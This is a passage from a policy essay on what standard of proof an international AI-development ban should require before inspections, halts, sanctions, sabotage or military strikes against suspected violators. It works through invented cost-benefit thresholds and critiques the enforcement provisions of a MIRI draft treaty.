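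Jellema also discusses proposals to require a minimum level of confidence in the probability estimate itself. A 50% estimate from tests with known error rates is much better than one from a single defector's story, although the formula treats them alike. Many early estimates under an AI ban would be more like the defector's, because nobody yet knows the error rates of the tests.

### When a missed violation could be catastrophic

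Supporters of a ban fear much worse outcomes than those of ordinary arms control violations. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the arguments that the first state to automate AI research might gain an insurmountable military lead or lose control of its own system. If stopping such a project has a benefit of 9,000 instead of 10, the rule allows force once the probability of a violation reaches about 1%. If the benefit is a million, the threshold is below 0.01%. A government using the 1% threshold could bomb all 1,000 data centres in the country where 2% break the rules, without evidence against any particular site.

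Criminal lawyers have faced a milder version of this problem. Jellema notes that some authors accept a low standard of proof for restricting people who seem dangerous, because they think it is worse to miss an offender than to restrict someone unnecessarily.

Force may fail if it comes after a model has been trained. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte. Bombing a data centre after training has finished would probably leave copies of the model intact elsewhere.

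Another reply is that force may start a war, which would also be a catastrophe. The next table adds both risks, again with invented numbers. The harm from a successful violation and the harm from a war are each 9,000.

| Assumptions about the strike | B | C | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works, no wider war | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Works one time in ten, no wider war | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| Works one time in ten, 5% chance of the war | 450 | 540 | 55% |
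| Works one time in ten, 10% chance of the war | 0 | 990 | Never |

The risk of war raises the harm of bombing an innocent state and also lowers the benefit of bombing a guilty one, because the war would be just as bad in either case. In the last row, bombing is a mistake even against a state that is certainly cheating. The decision depends on whether the strike is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one. Assuming a worse AI catastrophe changes this only if it would also be worse than the war.

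This argument is strong against striking a nuclear power but weak against striking a small state that can't retaliate, for which the threshold stays near 9%. A treaty that exposed only weak states to attack would give them a reason to acquire nuclear weapons. Governments also tend to underestimate the harm of supposedly limited strikes. The Center for International Policy's critical commentary *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes that the February 2026 attack on Iran killed the country's supreme leader and that a strike on a girls' school reportedly killed nearly a hundred children.

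Low thresholds also encourage forgery. Suppose governments initially see a 0.5% chance that a small state is cheating. A rival could raise that estimate to 1% with evidence that seems only twice as likely if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. Raising it to 9% would take evidence that seems about 20 times as likely, and raising it to 90% would take evidence that seems about 1,800 times as likely. Almost any defector's story would be enough to raise the estimate to 1%. A state that could be bombed on a 1% suspicion would also gain little by obeying the treaty, since even perfect obedience might not bring suspicion below 1%.

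The best reply is that governments can often learn more before they strike. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how doctors use two thresholds when a test is available. Below the lower one they do nothing, above the higher one they treat at once, and in between they test. Suppose an inspection of the small state had a 90% chance of detecting a violation if there was one, and a 5% chance of wrongly finding one if there was not. Striking at once would then be better than inspecting first only if the probability of a violation were above 49%, compared with 9% if inspection were impossible. If waiting for the result halved the strike's chance of success, the 49% threshold would fall to 15%.

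The catastrophe objection is therefore partly right, because weak evidence does justify mild, reversible measures. If switching off a data centre's chips for a month does 10 units of harm to an innocent operator, and the benefit against a violator is 900 on the same scale, the rule allows it when the probability of a violation is about 1%. The objection is a poor argument for bombing unless a government has good reason to think that no inspection could happen in time, that the strike would work and that it wouldn't start a major war.

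### Three positions on the threshold

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues defend a low threshold, with much of the burden of proof on the suspect. A member may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or "imminently intends" to do so. *Article XII*, the corresponding text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same wording.

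Neither text defines "credible evidence". The phrase is close to the "credible information" that the MIRI draft requires for an inspection, so the draft may require little more proof for an air strike than for an inspection. A strike is also procedurally easier, because an inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, while a single government can decide on a Protective Action. For sanctions, the draft lets the Executive Council act if it "determines there was a violation", but sets no standard of proof.

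As further safeguards, the draft says that governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. A government that uses force must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that an explicit threat deters violations. Both points are reasonable, but neither requires a low standard of proof, and a threat deters best when states that comply have nothing to fear from it.

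International lawyers who want to limit preventive war defend a much higher threshold. O'Connell requires clear and convincing evidence. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook, allows anticipatory self-defence only if a state is almost sure that an attack is coming and of who will launch it, when and where. Advocates of preventive self-defence do not require that certainty and stress the size of the threat instead.

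An illegal training run would almost never meet the stricter test, because training a model is not an attack and nobody could know when or how the system would do harm. On this view, governments that want to bomb a data centre should ask the Security Council for authorization. That is sound when the violator is a small state, but the United States and China, which have most of the capacity to break the ban, could each veto a resolution against itself.

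A third position is to require more proof for more severe responses. Baker and colleagues come close to this in their advice on ambiguous findings. They list increasingly serious steps, none of which is force: asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious site more closely, using more intrusive checks, switching off chips during the investigation, and imposing partial penalties. They don't attach a level of proof to each step, but the cost rule can supply one.

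In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a separate dialogue would meet by November. Neither would enforce a treaty, but a working channel would let one government ask the other about a suspicious data centre before accusing it in public.

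Cyber sabotage is hard to place on a scale that requires more proof for harsher responses. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as a use of force, so the attacker would not have to show that it acted in self-defence. The harm to an innocent state could still be serious if the damaged system ran a hospital or a power grid. Sabotage also works best in secret, so the accused state may never learn of the accusation or get a chance to answer it. A treaty should require at least as much proof for sabotage as for sanctions.

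The ladder fits the cost rule better than either single threshold, because any one standard would be too strict for inspections or too lax for bombing. But a guilty state can use every step to gain time.

### Halting first and deciding later

International findings have been slow. Investigators took six months to blame Syria for Khan Shaykhun and three years for Ltamenah, and the first MH17 verdict took more than eight years. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of roughly 2 to 8 in six months and 27 to more than 200,000 in three years. Progress at the higher rate may not last three years, and a ban on research should slow it, but an investigation as slow as the one into Ltamenah could end with a finding about a computing limit that no longer prevented anything.

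Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing power at which a policy stops working. As dangerous training needs fewer chips, more actors can break the rules and enforcement gets harder. The evidence would probably also get weaker, because small sites are harder to find and watch. A treaty that demanded near certainty for every response might therefore become unenforceable sooner than one that allowed a halt on weaker evidence.

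A finding of noncompliance may also come too late to act on. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even if it has deleted them all. Governments would then have to watch every small cluster able to run the model. He adds that nobody may know when AI development has passed the point of no return, so he recommends caution.

The MIRI draft sets much shorter deadlines. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision to send them. If the Council decides immediately, this takes about six days, long enough for 2,000 H100 chips at full speed to pass the draft's training limit. Shortening the deadlines further would leave an innocent operator no time to find its records.

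Courts deal with a similar problem through provisional measures, temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until a final judgment. The Gambia asked the International Court of Justice for such measures against Myanmar in November 2019. Ten weeks later, the judges ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide and preserve evidence. They only had to find that the rights at stake were plausible and that there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The judgment on whether Myanmar had committed genocide took almost seven years.

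Under an AI ban, the equivalent would be an order to stop a training run or switch off a site's chips, and to preserve all records. Baker and colleagues would reserve this for extreme cases because of the economic cost, but that cost may be tolerable at most sites. At about $2 an hour for each H100, a price they use in another calculation, switching off 10,000 chips for 30 days would cost an operator $14.4 million in lost computing. A common fund could repay operators that inspectors cleared, which would reduce C and justify a halt on weaker evidence. Hospitals and other essential services would need exemptions or replacement computing.

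Scher and colleagues already let the treaty's technical body pause an approved training run that shows worrying abilities. The body's head can also tighten the limits on training immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A halt at a suspected site should expire in the same way, because a provisional order can otherwise last for years. The Security Council's 2006 order that Iran suspend enrichment, made under the Charter's article on provisional measures, stayed in force for more than nine years.

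A halt does nothing about hidden sites, and a state might refuse to stop a military data centre even if the treaty required it. Rivals could also use repeated complaints to keep a competitor's chips idle. Limiting how many halts each government may request would reduce that risk. The draft has a similar cap of 20 inspections a year in any one country.

### Rules to settle before a dispute

Refusing inspectors access should be a breach in itself, as it is under nuclear inspection agreements. It could then justify a halt and later sanctions even if nobody learned what the site contained, but it should not by itself justify force. Suppose one alarm has put the chance of a violation at 27%, and that 90% of guilty states and 40% of innocent ones would refuse a visit. Refusal then raises the chance to only about 45%. If inspectors protected secrets well enough that just 10% of innocent states refused,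 it would rise to 77%. Better confidentiality rules would therefore make refusals rarer and stronger evidence of a violation.

The people who establish the facts should be separate from the governments that vote on the response. The MIRI draft has a technical body, but the Executive Council appoints its head and can recall them at any time, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions. Barring members from voting on their own cases would not work while the Council has only two members, because the accuser would decide alone. Instead, experts from other countries could publish a finding on each claim, with a level of confidence, and governments would vote only on how to respond. Governments could still refuse to act, but they would find it harder to dispute the facts.

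The draft makes it risky to submit secret intelligence, because the technical body has to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. If China submitted intelligence about an American site, the Americans would see it and might work out who had supplied it. Both countries would probably keep their best evidence to themselves. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the draft's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities.

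A better approach would let the technical body keep its sources secret but limit what unseen evidence can prove. Secret intelligence could be enough for an inspection, but no state should face sanctions unless inspectors have confirmed at least one important part of the accusation themselves. The rest could be challenged as it is in some British national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against it for someone who may not see it. A special advocate with technical training could ask whether two intelligence reports came from the same source, or whether a weather simulation would explain the power readings.

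The accused state also needs a right of reply, but not before every measure. Inspectors could order a halt first and hear the operator within five days. That should be enough time to hand over a training log or identify an unusual computing job, but it is too short for a state to show that a document is forged. Before sanctions, the accused state should receive a summary of every allegation and have time to answer it. Iran complained, plausibly, that it did not have that time in 2025.

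Consequences should be automatic only where inspectors have seen the breach themselves. Automatic consequences avoid a veto, as snapback did, but they can follow a false accusation. Scher and colleagues mention chips with built-in locks that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. One government could then shut down another's AI industry without presenting evidence, by refusing to renew. A safer design would renew licences automatically unless the technical body certified a witnessed breach, such as a refused visit or chips running after an order to stop. Allegations that depended on inference would go to a vote.

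A state could also commit several violations that each look ambiguous. If five incidents each have a 40% chance of being a violation, and the chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them is. A body that judged each incident separately against a 50% threshold would act on none of them. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this strategy. A treaty could also let inspectors make a finding on the whole pattern, but they would first have to check for a common cause, because one faulty sensor might have set off all five alarms.

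False findings will happen, and the draft does little to correct them. Members may not retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the draft's requirements, and a state that was innocent receives no compensation. A strike based on forged but credible evidence might meet every requirement. Sanctions should expire unless governments renew them on current evidence, and the accused should be able to ask an independent reviewer to reopen the case. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council consider whether a state that has abused the right to request an inspection should pay some of the costs. An AI treaty could go further and suspend that right for a government that knowingly submits false evidence. None of these measures would help people already killed by a strike, which is the main reason force should require far more proof than any other response.
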